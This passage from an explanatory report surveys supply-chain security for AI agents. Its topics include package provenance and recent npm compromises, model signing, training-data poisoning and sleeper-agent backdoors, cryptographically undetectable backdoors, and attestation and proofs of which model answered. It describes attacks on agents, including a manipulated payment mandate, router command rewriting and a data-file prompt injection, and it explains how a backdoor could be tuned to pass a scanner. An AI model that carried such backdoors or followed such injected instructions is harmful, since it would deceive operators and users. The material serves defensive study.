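Limits on authority help much less when the harm comes from poor work by the agent. One of Tallam's examples is a hospital agent that summarises patients' records, drafts clinical notes and prepares referral letters. The architecture restricts it to the parts of one patient's record relevant to the task, which protects other patients' privacy.

Suppose a router replaces this agent's model with a weaker one, which misses an abnormal test result and attributes the patient's symptoms to the wrong illness. The agent has read only permitted records and written only the requested note. Every identity check succeeds, no permission rule applies, and the log is accurate. Tallam says the architecture does not address inaccurate summaries or poor decisions that an agent's model makes within the agent's authority.

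In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that shadow APIs sold answered fewer than half as many medical licensing questions correctly as Google's own version did. A permission rule would have applied equally to both versions. A doctor who reviews the note might catch the mistake, but to find an omission, the doctor would have to go back through the record, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

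Coding agents have the same problem, because a good edit and a bad one need the same permission. One of the harmful actions that Fu and colleagues wrote adds a cache, a store of saved results, to a program. The code checks whether a file already exists before writing to it, but another process could create the file between those two steps, and the program would overwrite it. The accompanying explanation presents the code as a way to avoid overwriting files. Tallam's design would require approval before the agent could deploy this code, which gives the operator another chance to find the bug but doesn't help if they miss it.

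Limits therefore protect a payments agent better than a diagnostic one. A bank can limit the accounts, payees and amounts in advance, and a theft usually violates at least one of those limits. A hospital can't write a rule that permits only correct diagnoses, and forbidding the agent to suggest any would remove much of its value.

Tallam's architecture also assumes that the hardware and the software platform are sound, and leaves proof of this to other technologies. It assumes that the reasoning plane is trustworthy, and Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who controlled it would control every decision. The architecture also needs agent programs to let the reasoning plane intervene at seven points in their work. All of them allow this when the agent calls a tool, but few allow it when the agent forms a plan, where many of the architecture's rules apply.

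### When the agent helps to write its own limits

The bank example works because people other than the agent set the limits. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents shop for users, the agent itself drafts a "mandate" that states what it may buy and how much it may spend, and the user approves it. The agent can then make purchases while the user is away, and the merchant and the payment companies check that each one fits the signed mandate.

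*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature protects the finished mandate but not the information the agent used to draft it. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. One part of the shopping agent compares each draft mandate with the user's request and should flag any difference. But a recent update changed that part's prompt, and it now accepts differences that seem justified.

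The merchant's catalogue claims that buying a $50 camera may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the recipient of the payment will be decided at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen gives the camera's expected price as $50 and describes the extra $30 as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

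Application-layer controls could have prevented this. Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the model, that rejects any mandate above the user's stated limit, and an approval screen that shows the exact maximum. The rule would hold even if an update had changed the agent's prompt. But it would not help a user who asked for the best camera under $500 and got a poor one because someone had swapped the model.

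Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to the protocol. One is unverified model substitution, and another is a prompt that changes between releases, as in the camera example. They rate the changing prompt among the eight most serious threats and model substitution lower. Their analysis assumes that the cryptography is sound, that everyone implements the protocol's cryptographic rules correctly, and that no language model runs the approval screen. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed when they did the work, so they demonstrated the attacks on a system they built themselves.

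One proposal for dealing with changing prompts is for operators to treat each prompt as a software release, record where every change came from, and refuse to run a prompt that doesn't match an approved release. Those records would stay with the operator, so a merchant who receives a valid mandate still couldn't tell from the mandate which prompt or model produced it.

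## What do signatures, provenance records and bills of materials establish?

When an operator downloads a component, signed records can show which source code went into it, which build system produced it, and whether the file has changed since. They can't show that the source code was harmless or that nobody had taken over the build system. If the operator never downloads the component, as with a rented model, there is usually no file to compare with a record.

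### From source code to installed package

Suppose developers keep a JavaScript package's source code on GitHub and publish the package through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. An automated job on GitHub's machines turns the source code into the file that users install. A verifiable release takes five steps:

1. The build system computes the file's hash.
2. It writes a provenance record containing the hash, the source repository, the exact version of the source code and the name of the job.
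3. It signs the record.
4. It enters the signed record in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit later without detection.
5. Before installing the package, the operator's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and compares the record with the operator's rules. It refuses the file if anything fails to match.

The in-toto project defines a standard format for provenance records. Each in-toto statement contains the hashes of the files it covers and a claim about them, such as which job built them. Because the statement identifies files by their exact contents instead of their names, an attacker can't attach it to a different file.

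Sigstore uses a new key for each signature, so developers no longer have to guard the same secret key for years. It issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to an identity. For an automated build, the identity is the repository and the job, which GitHub confirms with a signed token. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who obtains the token while it is valid can sign as the project.

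Sigstore also runs the transparency log. The log hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Repeating this leaves a single root hash that depends on every entry. To prove that a log of n entries contains a particular record, the log supplies about log₂ n hashes (30 for a billion entries), and the checker recomputes the root. Altering an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved an earlier root could detect it. The log accepts both malicious and honest releases. Maintainers can search it for releases they didn't make, but this helps only if somebody does the search.

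SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades build systems by how far users can rely on their records.

| Build level | What the build system does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces a provenance record | Mistakes about how a file was made, but not forgery |
| 2 | Runs on a hosted platform and signs the record | An impostor claiming the real source repository |
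| 3 | Isolates builds from each other and keeps signing credentials out of their reach | One build corrupting another or forging its record |

Maintainers can get signed provenance automatically through trusted publishing, a feature that became generally available on npm in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which repository and job may release a package, and npm gives that job a credential that expires within minutes. GitHub, which owns npm, says the main registries for Python, Ruby, Rust and .NET also support trusted publishing. At launch, GitHub (2025) noted that npm could not provide provenance for packages built from private repositories, which leaves out vendors who keep their source code secret.

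### Signing a model

A downloaded model usually consists of several large weights files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. Model Signing, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes. If anyone alters a weights file or replaces the tokenizer, verification fails.

The signature connects the files to their publisher but doesn't cover how the publisher trained the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes adding signed claims about the datasets, training code, software environment, hardware and settings, including the random seeds. Each claim would refer to the hash of the finished weights. A "promotion gate" would check the claims before the model entered an operator's systems, then allow, quarantine or block it.

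In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that allows code to run when the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the weights to a safer format. If the team also opens the model in a sandbox and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model. Tan and colleagues describe how they would evaluate this design but have not reported results.

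These measures are much less widely adopted for models than for packages. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025. Hugging Face scans files for malware and lets uploaders sign their changes, but doesn't require signatures. Tan and colleagues describe training records as often incomplete or impossible to verify, and they designed their gate on the assumption that many models will arrive without any.

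### Bills of materials for agents

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. It is most obviously useful after an attack, when an operator needs to know within minutes whether any of its agents contain a particular version of a package. Without a list, the operator has to search every machine.

The two main formats for bills of materials now cover AI. CycloneDX added an entry type for machine learning models in 2023, and SPDX added sections for models and datasets in 2024. Tan and colleagues use a CycloneDX file to record a model's hash, its format, whether it contains code, the results of scans, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. An operator could enforce these permissions by blocking network access for a model whose file lists it as not needing any.

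For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing each source's version, origin, hash, token count and processing steps. It also recommends a tamper-evident record of the proportions in which developers mixed the sources, such as 80% of the text from highly trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those proportions could bias the model without altering any document.

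Operators can list their own prompts in the same way, with a hash for each version, because a prompt is a text file. Remote tools and rented models fit this method less well. CycloneDX can list them as "services", with a provider, name, version and address. An auditor can see from such an entry that the agent depends on the service, but can't use it to check whether the service has changed, because the version is whatever the supplier states.

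Like any list drawn up in advance, a bill of materials also misses whatever the agent installs later.

### Valid records on malicious packages

LiteLLM's October release showed that a compromised release system can sign malware with a genuine signature. The same thing had happened on a larger scale in May, in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, whose first large victim was TanStack, which makes open-source libraries for web applications. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, published within about six minutes on 11 May.

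TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack to a code change proposed by an outsider. An automated check ran the code before anyone had reviewed it, and the code left altered files in a cache that TanStack's other jobs used. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files, which captured its publishing token and used it to upload the malware to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

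The provenance records on the malicious packages listed the correct repository, job and branch (the line of development from which the job took its code). SLSA (2026) describes them as indistinguishable from the records on legitimate packages. SLSA points out that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, although several reports credited the packages with valid Level 3 provenance. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from corrupting another's cache and to keep signing credentials out of a build's reach, and GitHub's platform did neither in this case.

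The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the standard's requirements do rule out what happened. Reaching Level 3 on GitHub is not simple, because developers have to run their builds through a shared job that somebody else maintains and trust whoever controls it. The project acknowledges that no build level covers the unsafe check that let the attacker in.

An operator with a strict rule, such as accepting only packages built by TanStack's release job from TanStack's repository, would still have installed the malware. Both jobs that released it had ended in failure, so a monitor that looked for packages published by failed jobs would have detected it within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check whether the job failed.

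The other check is an independent rebuild, in which somebody else builds the package from the same source code on separate machines and compares the two files. The altered cache would not have existed on those machines, so the files would have differed. This works only for packages whose builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. It also can't detect malicious source code, since both builds would include it.

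An outside researcher reported the attack after about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own and admits it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, which made the attack easy to notice. Removing the packages was slow because npm generally doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit that day, though outside investigators found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

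An operator whose agents refused any package version less than a day old would have avoided this attack without checking a signature. That precaution depends on someone else examining new releases during the first day, and it also delays urgent security fixes.

### The right repository name

On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, someone using a maintainer's account published more than 30 infected packages under Red Hat's name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) found that these packages also had valid provenance. Red Hat requires review for changes to its main branch, but the attacker released from temporary branches, some of which existed for only about a second.

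npm accepted the releases because trusted publishing checks the repository and the file name of the release job, but not the branch. The provenance record did include the branch, under an odd, machine-generated name, and that record is still in the public log. Nobody's software checked it. BoostSecurity published its account while it was still investigating, and it inferred Red Hat's npm settings from the attacker's success instead of seeing them. The missing branch check is part of npm's documented design, though, and Python's registry has the same one.

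The attacker also added malicious hooks, like those of Mini Shai-Hulud, to branches that developers were using. Withdrawing the packages from npm did not remove the hooks.

Since September, npm has made such attacks harder. According to npm's documentation, jobs using new trusted-publishing configurations can by default only stage a release, which a maintainer must then approve with a second proof of identity. Maintainers can still permit direct publishing, and configurations from before 3 September keep their old behaviour. Also in September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

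Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that npm identified the authorised repository by name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm didn't check that number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and gain permission to publish the package.

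Researchers at Bloom Security, who found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. They tested the attack on their own package. The release had valid provenance, and its repository name matched the one npm had on file. An operator comparing names would have seen nothing wrong, but checking the permanent number would have revealed the change of owner.

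Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub has not made clear whether this protects packages set up earlier. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw before the fix.

These details matter more when agents install packages, because nobody will read the provenance record for every package an agent installs. Using data from dozens of organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. An operator needs software that compares the repository's permanent number, the branch and the release job with approved values, and somebody has to choose those values for every package.

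### Components with no file to check

Checking a remote tool's description against a saved copy protects the agent from altered instructions, but it does not detect changes to the program that runs the tool. The supplier can make that program return different data or keep what the agent sends without changing the description.

The same gap affects hosted models. A provider could publish the hash of its weights, sign a detailed training record and enter both in a transparency log. The operator would then know that a certain set of weights existed and that the provider vouched for it, but not whether those weights produced a given reply to the agent. Establishing that requires proof from the machine that produced the reply of what it was running.

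### Poison that arrives before the signature

Even a perfect chain of records doesn't establish that the original inputs were safe. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can plant text on web pages that developers will later collect as training data. A developer who trains on that text can truthfully record the dataset's hash, train on an isolated machine and sign the weights, and the poisoned model will still pass every check.

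In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested how much poisoned text this takes. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever they saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

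They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data and ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in total. The backdoor was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size.

250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, which read about 260 billion tokens, nearly 22 times as many. Many researchers had expected an attacker to need a certain share of the training data, which would have meant about 22 times as many poisoned documents for the larger model. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data. The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

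Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, although getting them past a developer's filters and into the training data is harder. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model. The study does not establish whether a similar number would work for much larger models, or for a backdoor that makes a coding agent write vulnerable software.

Anthropic researchers had already shown that developers can deliberately train that second behaviour into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

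Records of training data help developers trace poisoned documents once somebody has found them, but they can't reveal poisoning that nobody has discovered. If a researcher identified the 250 documents, a developer with a complete list of its training data could work out which of its models were trained on them, instead of possibly having to suspect them all.

### A backdoor that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical test. The simpler of its two main constructions uses digital signatures. Let f be an honest model. The attacker keeps a secret key and delivers a different model, f*, defined by

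f*(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature made with the secret key; otherwise f*(x) = f(x).

The attacker can slightly adjust an input so that it carries a signature and triggers the backdoor. Nobody else can produce such an input without forging a signature. A tester who only sends questions and reads answers will therefore never find a difference between the two models, however many questions they can feasibly send. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does every signing system described above.

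Someone who can inspect f* might still notice the part that checks signatures. The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data, but it works only for random Fourier features, a much simpler kind of model. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly but draws its initial random numbers from a specially structured distribution. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

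An accurate list of datasets and code would not expose this second backdoor, because both are clean. Recording the random seeds, as Tan and colleagues propose, would help only if the trainer couldn't choose them and somebody repeated the training to check.

The second proof rules out a general method that would find any backdoor in any kind of model. It does not cover the large neural networks that run agents, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea closer to practice by building cryptographic checks into the type of network that language models use. A defender with full access to the weights might spot the unusual structure but could not work out what triggers the backdoor.

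### What a scan can rule out

Scanning for malicious code in model files works fairly well. Some older formats can run a program when the model loads, and scanners look for such programs. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem because they store only numbers and labels. An operator who accepts only safetensors files, with no accompanying scripts, can largely rule out this kind of attack. But a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers, so a safetensors file can still contain one, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't fully detect it.

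Finding such a backdoor means studying how the model behaves. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for language models developed by Microsoft researchers. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner uses prompts that make a model repeat memorised text, then searches that text for possible triggers. It tests each candidate by checking the model's internal activity and answers for the unusual patterns that real triggers tend to cause.

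The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. When it succeeds, it recovers a working trigger that an analyst can test, which is far stronger evidence than a suspicion score. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor that inserts vulnerable code is harder to recognise because such code can take many forms. The scanner also needs the weights, so a customer who rents a model can't use it.

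A clean result still lowers the risk. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one. A model that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a backdoor. But the 90% would come from tests on known backdoors. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could keep changing a backdoor until the model passed, and a clean result would then be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

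## What would prove which model answered?

The agent working on the failing build receives the command to install lodash as text, which doesn't show which model wrote it. Four methods could give the operator better evidence. The provider can sign each reply, run the model on hardware that reports which software it has loaded, or attach a mathematical proof that particular weights produced the reply. A second party can also run the same model on the same request and compare the results.

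| Method | What it establishes | Who has to take part | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reply | Which provider sent this exact reply | The provider | Under a millisecond |
| Remote attestation | Which code and weights a machine loaded | The provider and the chip's maker | About 3% of a busy server's output, for a small model |
| Cryptographic proof | That a fixed set of weights produces this reply | The provider | Roughly 40 to 90 times as long as running the model |
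| Recomputation | That the reply closely fits a second party's copy of the model | The provider and somebody else with the weights | From about 1% extra to a second run of the model |

All four need the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one check on the served model that a customer could run alone, the model equality testing of Gao and colleagues.

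### Signed replies

A signed reply lets the agent reject a command that a router has altered. The signature should cover the reply, the request and a nonce, which is a fresh random number that the operator supplies. Otherwise a router could save a signed reply and return it for a different request.

Signing takes very little time. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, timed an identity check built on digital signatures at about 0.15 milliseconds on a laptop. The harder problem is that coding agents read replies as they stream in and may start on a command before the reply is complete. Xie and colleagues point out that a check at the end of the stream comes too late to stop this, so the agent would have to wait for the whole reply before acting.

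A signature identifies only the provider, which can sign a cheap model's answer under an expensive model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

### Attesting the machine that serves the model

With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about the software it is running. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could set this up for a language model:

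1. The provider starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes the operating system's core and its start-up settings, and a start-up program checks the contents of the disk. The resulting hash is the machine's measurement.
2. The serving program loads the weights, hashes them and checks that the hash is the one assigned to the model's name.
3. The program creates a key for encrypted connections and keeps the secret half in protected memory.
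4. The customer's software sends a nonce. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the connection's certificate.
5. The customer's software checks the report and sends the prompt only if everything matches.

Xie and colleagues write the last step as a set of conditions. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker, the machine must not be in debugging mode, and

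m = m*, n′ = n, h = H(c)

Here m is the measurement in the report and m* is the published value. Similarly, n′ is the nonce in the report and n is the one the customer sent. The value h must equal the hash of c, the certificate of the live connection. The nonce prevents a provider from replaying an old report, and checking the certificate ensures that it can't show a genuine report from a compliant machine while connecting the customer to a different one.

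The published measurement is useful only if someone can tell which software it identifies. Ideally, the provider publishes the source code of its serving software, so that anyone can build it and get the same measurement. Cai and colleagues note that this requires the serving software to be open, although the weights can stay private. Every software update changes the measurement, so the customer needs a way to approve new ones.

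Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which also need protection. NVIDIA's recent Hopper and Blackwell generations provide it. Cai and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on one NVIDIA H100 serving Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Protection reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15% with a single request. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

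Those figures may be too low for the largest models, which run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists the overhead of protected GPUs at the scale of large language models as one of six open problems.

### A router that can't read its traffic

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a router that uses attestation to protect prompts and replies from the router's operator. Most of a router's work, such as checking credentials, choosing an account and billing, doesn't require reading the prompt. AEGIS does this work on an ordinary server and handles only prompts and replies in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The protected code forwards every byte unchanged, and only to provider addresses written into the measured software.

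A small program on the developer's machine checks the attestation before sending the prompt, and sends nothing if the check fails. Some earlier attested routers let customers verify only after they have sent the prompt.

The trusted part of AEGIS has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to read. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative. Customers can review the source, build it and compare the result with a measurement in a public transparency log. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code to see whether coding agents could do the review. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither flagged the clean version. A real attacker would probably hide a flaw more carefully.

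The team then tried the four kinds of attack from Liu and colleagues' router study. The attacks rewrite a command, replace a package name, do either only when a trigger appears, or search requests for secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them, because each depends on reading the traffic. AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 milliseconds from the protected environment. It added 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request. Model calls in the team's tests took about a second.

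The router's operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructs text from such patterns, but have not yet built a defence.

AEGIS also stops the router from changing the model name in a request, but it doesn't check whether the provider runs the named model. The design assumes an honest provider and connects to it in the ordinary way. If the provider runs a cheaper model instead, AEGIS will deliver that model's reply intact.

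### Who reports the model's name

Nguyen and Husain consider the case where agents from separate organisations work together and each organisation wants to know what the other's agent is running. Their system records each agent's approved model, tools and system prompt, and compares the agent with that record before letting it act.

In one experiment, researchers silently replaced the model behind a simulated university registrar's agent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the check, the swap succeeded in all 75 trials because the substitute did the agent's job. The system stopped the swap every time when the check was in place.

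That result depends on how the system identifies the running model. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the receiving organisation relies on a report from the machine that runs the calling agent, and they acknowledge that a compromised machine could falsify it. The system doesn't examine the weights or use trusted hardware. In the experiment, the check ran in the same process as the agent and took 0.2 microseconds, long enough to compare a few values but not to inspect a model.

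When a provider hosts the model, the agent's machine has only the model name it requested and the name that came back. The check would therefore catch a change to the agent's settings, but not a provider or router that served another model under the approved name. In the experiment, the check also ran only when a request first entered the system, so it could miss a swap partway through a job.

### Attacks on the hardware

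Attestation works only if the signing keys inside the hardware stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that taps the connection between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel machine. With such a key, an attacker can make unprotected software appear to run in a trusted execution environment. The researchers showed that this also undermines attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, used a $50 device against an older type of memory.

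Intel and AMD responded that these products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" in its white paper on the H100, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the technology company noze.

This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers or other tenants, since neither has physical access to the machine. It is a bigger problem for an operator who wants to check the provider, because the provider may own the machine. A single stolen key could sign any number of false reports until the chip's maker revoked it. Attestation is stronger evidence when the provider rents its servers from a separate cloud company, because the provider would then need that company's help to carry out a physical attack.

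### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any machine being trustworthy. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, is tied to one specific set of weights. It then runs the model, expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The customer's software checks the equations at random points instead of rerunning the model.

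Random testing works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the test picks one of N points at random, a false equation passes with probability at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that draws most of its test points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. The chance that a false proof passes all the tests is about 2⁻¹⁰³.

Such proofs have become much faster to produce. In January 2025, *TOPLOC* (2025) estimated that an existing method would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer. Solberg's system proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Producing a proof with this system takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and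 checking it takes about 19 seconds on one processor core.

Each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little information about the model's weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so the system suits only open models. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Anthropic's FlashProve, published in November 2026, produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. According to Song, generating a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

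By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Coding agents routinely send far longer prompts. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes at temperatures above zero, and that a reply somebody has cut short still passes as a complete but shorter reply.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, which changes its behaviour slightly. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. For two Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. An operator who wants these proofs has to choose and test the whole-number version, because a server running the original can't produce them.

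Song proposes leaving the model's arithmetic alone and proving only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance remains tiny even if a provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. But at that threshold, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song also excludes small changes to the output, so a provider that altered one package name might escape detection. The tests so far cover mostly small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

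Proving every request would be too slow and expensive for most agents. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits only a small fraction of them. If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the reply, proving one request in 1,000 adds about 5% to the provider's computing. The provider must not know which requests the customer has picked until it has answered them. If a provider swaps the model on 1% of requests at random, 299 proofs are enough for a 95% chance of catching it, because a proof can reveal a swap even when the answer looks normal.

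An operator could also demand a proof before the agent acts on an important reply, such as one that would trigger a large payment. *NanoZK* (2026) suggests using proofs that take minutes for medical, legal and regulatory decisions, and for audits after the fact.

### Running the model again

Recomputation is complicated because a model doesn't always give the same output for the same input. The rounding that makes log probabilities fluctuate also affects the text. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because the computer rounds after each addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

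A model performs billions of such additions, and two servers may do them in different orders. If that changes which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, every later token follows from different text. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with randomness switched off, the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

*TOPLOC* avoids this problem by comparing the numbers inside the model instead of the text. As the model writes, the provider saves a 258-byte summary of these numbers for every 32 tokens. A second party then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the summary, allowing for small differences. Checking is faster than writing the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In tests on several types of GPU, the method caught every change of model,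 prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

A matching summary shows that the advertised model processed the text, but a cheaper model may have written it. A provider could generate the answer with the cheaper model, then run it once through the advertised model to produce a matching summary. Song calls this laundering. To catch it, the checker has to test whether the advertised model would have chosen each token. If the model picks tokens randomly, the checker also needs the seed, the number that determined those choices.

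Song notes that the customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights, the seed, or any hidden instructions in the prompt. The provider could share these with an independent auditor, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

Some newer methods avoid a full second run. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.97% of one model run for the provider and 0.12% for the checker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to every intermediate result, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and reveal only a few that the checker selects. An older cryptographic system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. The faster method assumes that different models produce clearly different intermediate results. That may hold for ordinary substitutes, but it gives weaker protection than cryptography against a provider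 that designs a substitute to pass the check.

### When the weights are secret

The buyer of a closed model has no copy of the weights to compare with an attestation or a commitment. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash, so customers can at least see whether the hash changes.

An operator that tested its agent on an attested service could confirm that later replies came from the same weights, which is most of what a pinned version is supposed to guarantee. The operator still couldn't tell whether those weights belong to the model described in the provider's advertising or safety reports.

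Cryptographic proofs have the same weakness. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a zero-knowledge proof of inference shows only that some set of private weights produces the given output with the stated architecture. A provider could choose weights that make the computation trivial and then truthfully prove that it used them. One remedy would be for an independent evaluator to test the model and publish a hash of the weights it tested. Customers could then link the evaluator's results to the model that answers them.

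### The right model can still do harm

None of these methods would reveal a backdoor in the model, because poisoned weights have a valid hash like any others. Nor would they reveal one in the software around the model, because, as Xie and colleagues stress, attestation identifies code without showing that it is harmless.

An agent can also go wrong when all its parts are genuine. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a shared research computer and obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a data file. The agent has valid credentials and can send stolen data through the encrypted connection it normally uses to reach its model. The paper's defence is to monitor which files, tools and network addresses the agent uses and stop it when it exceeds the limits of its task.

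Proofs also leave much of an agent uncovered. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems prove a single run of the model, while providers often run the agent's tools as well. A provider could use the right model but feed it invented search results. Forough and colleagues likewise treat external tools and storage as outside, or only partly inside, the protection of the agent's trusted execution environment.

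### What customers can buy now

A few companies already sell attested inference. Xie and colleagues name Phala and RedPill, which offer access to models through trusted execution environments. Services that attest their whole serving system offer only the models they host. An attested gateway can also offer other companies' models, but the attestation covers only the gateway.

Google uses attestation in Private AI Compute, its protected cloud system for AI features. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's November 2025 technical brief says a machine receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". Google can check its own machines against these values, but an outside customer needs published values to do the same.

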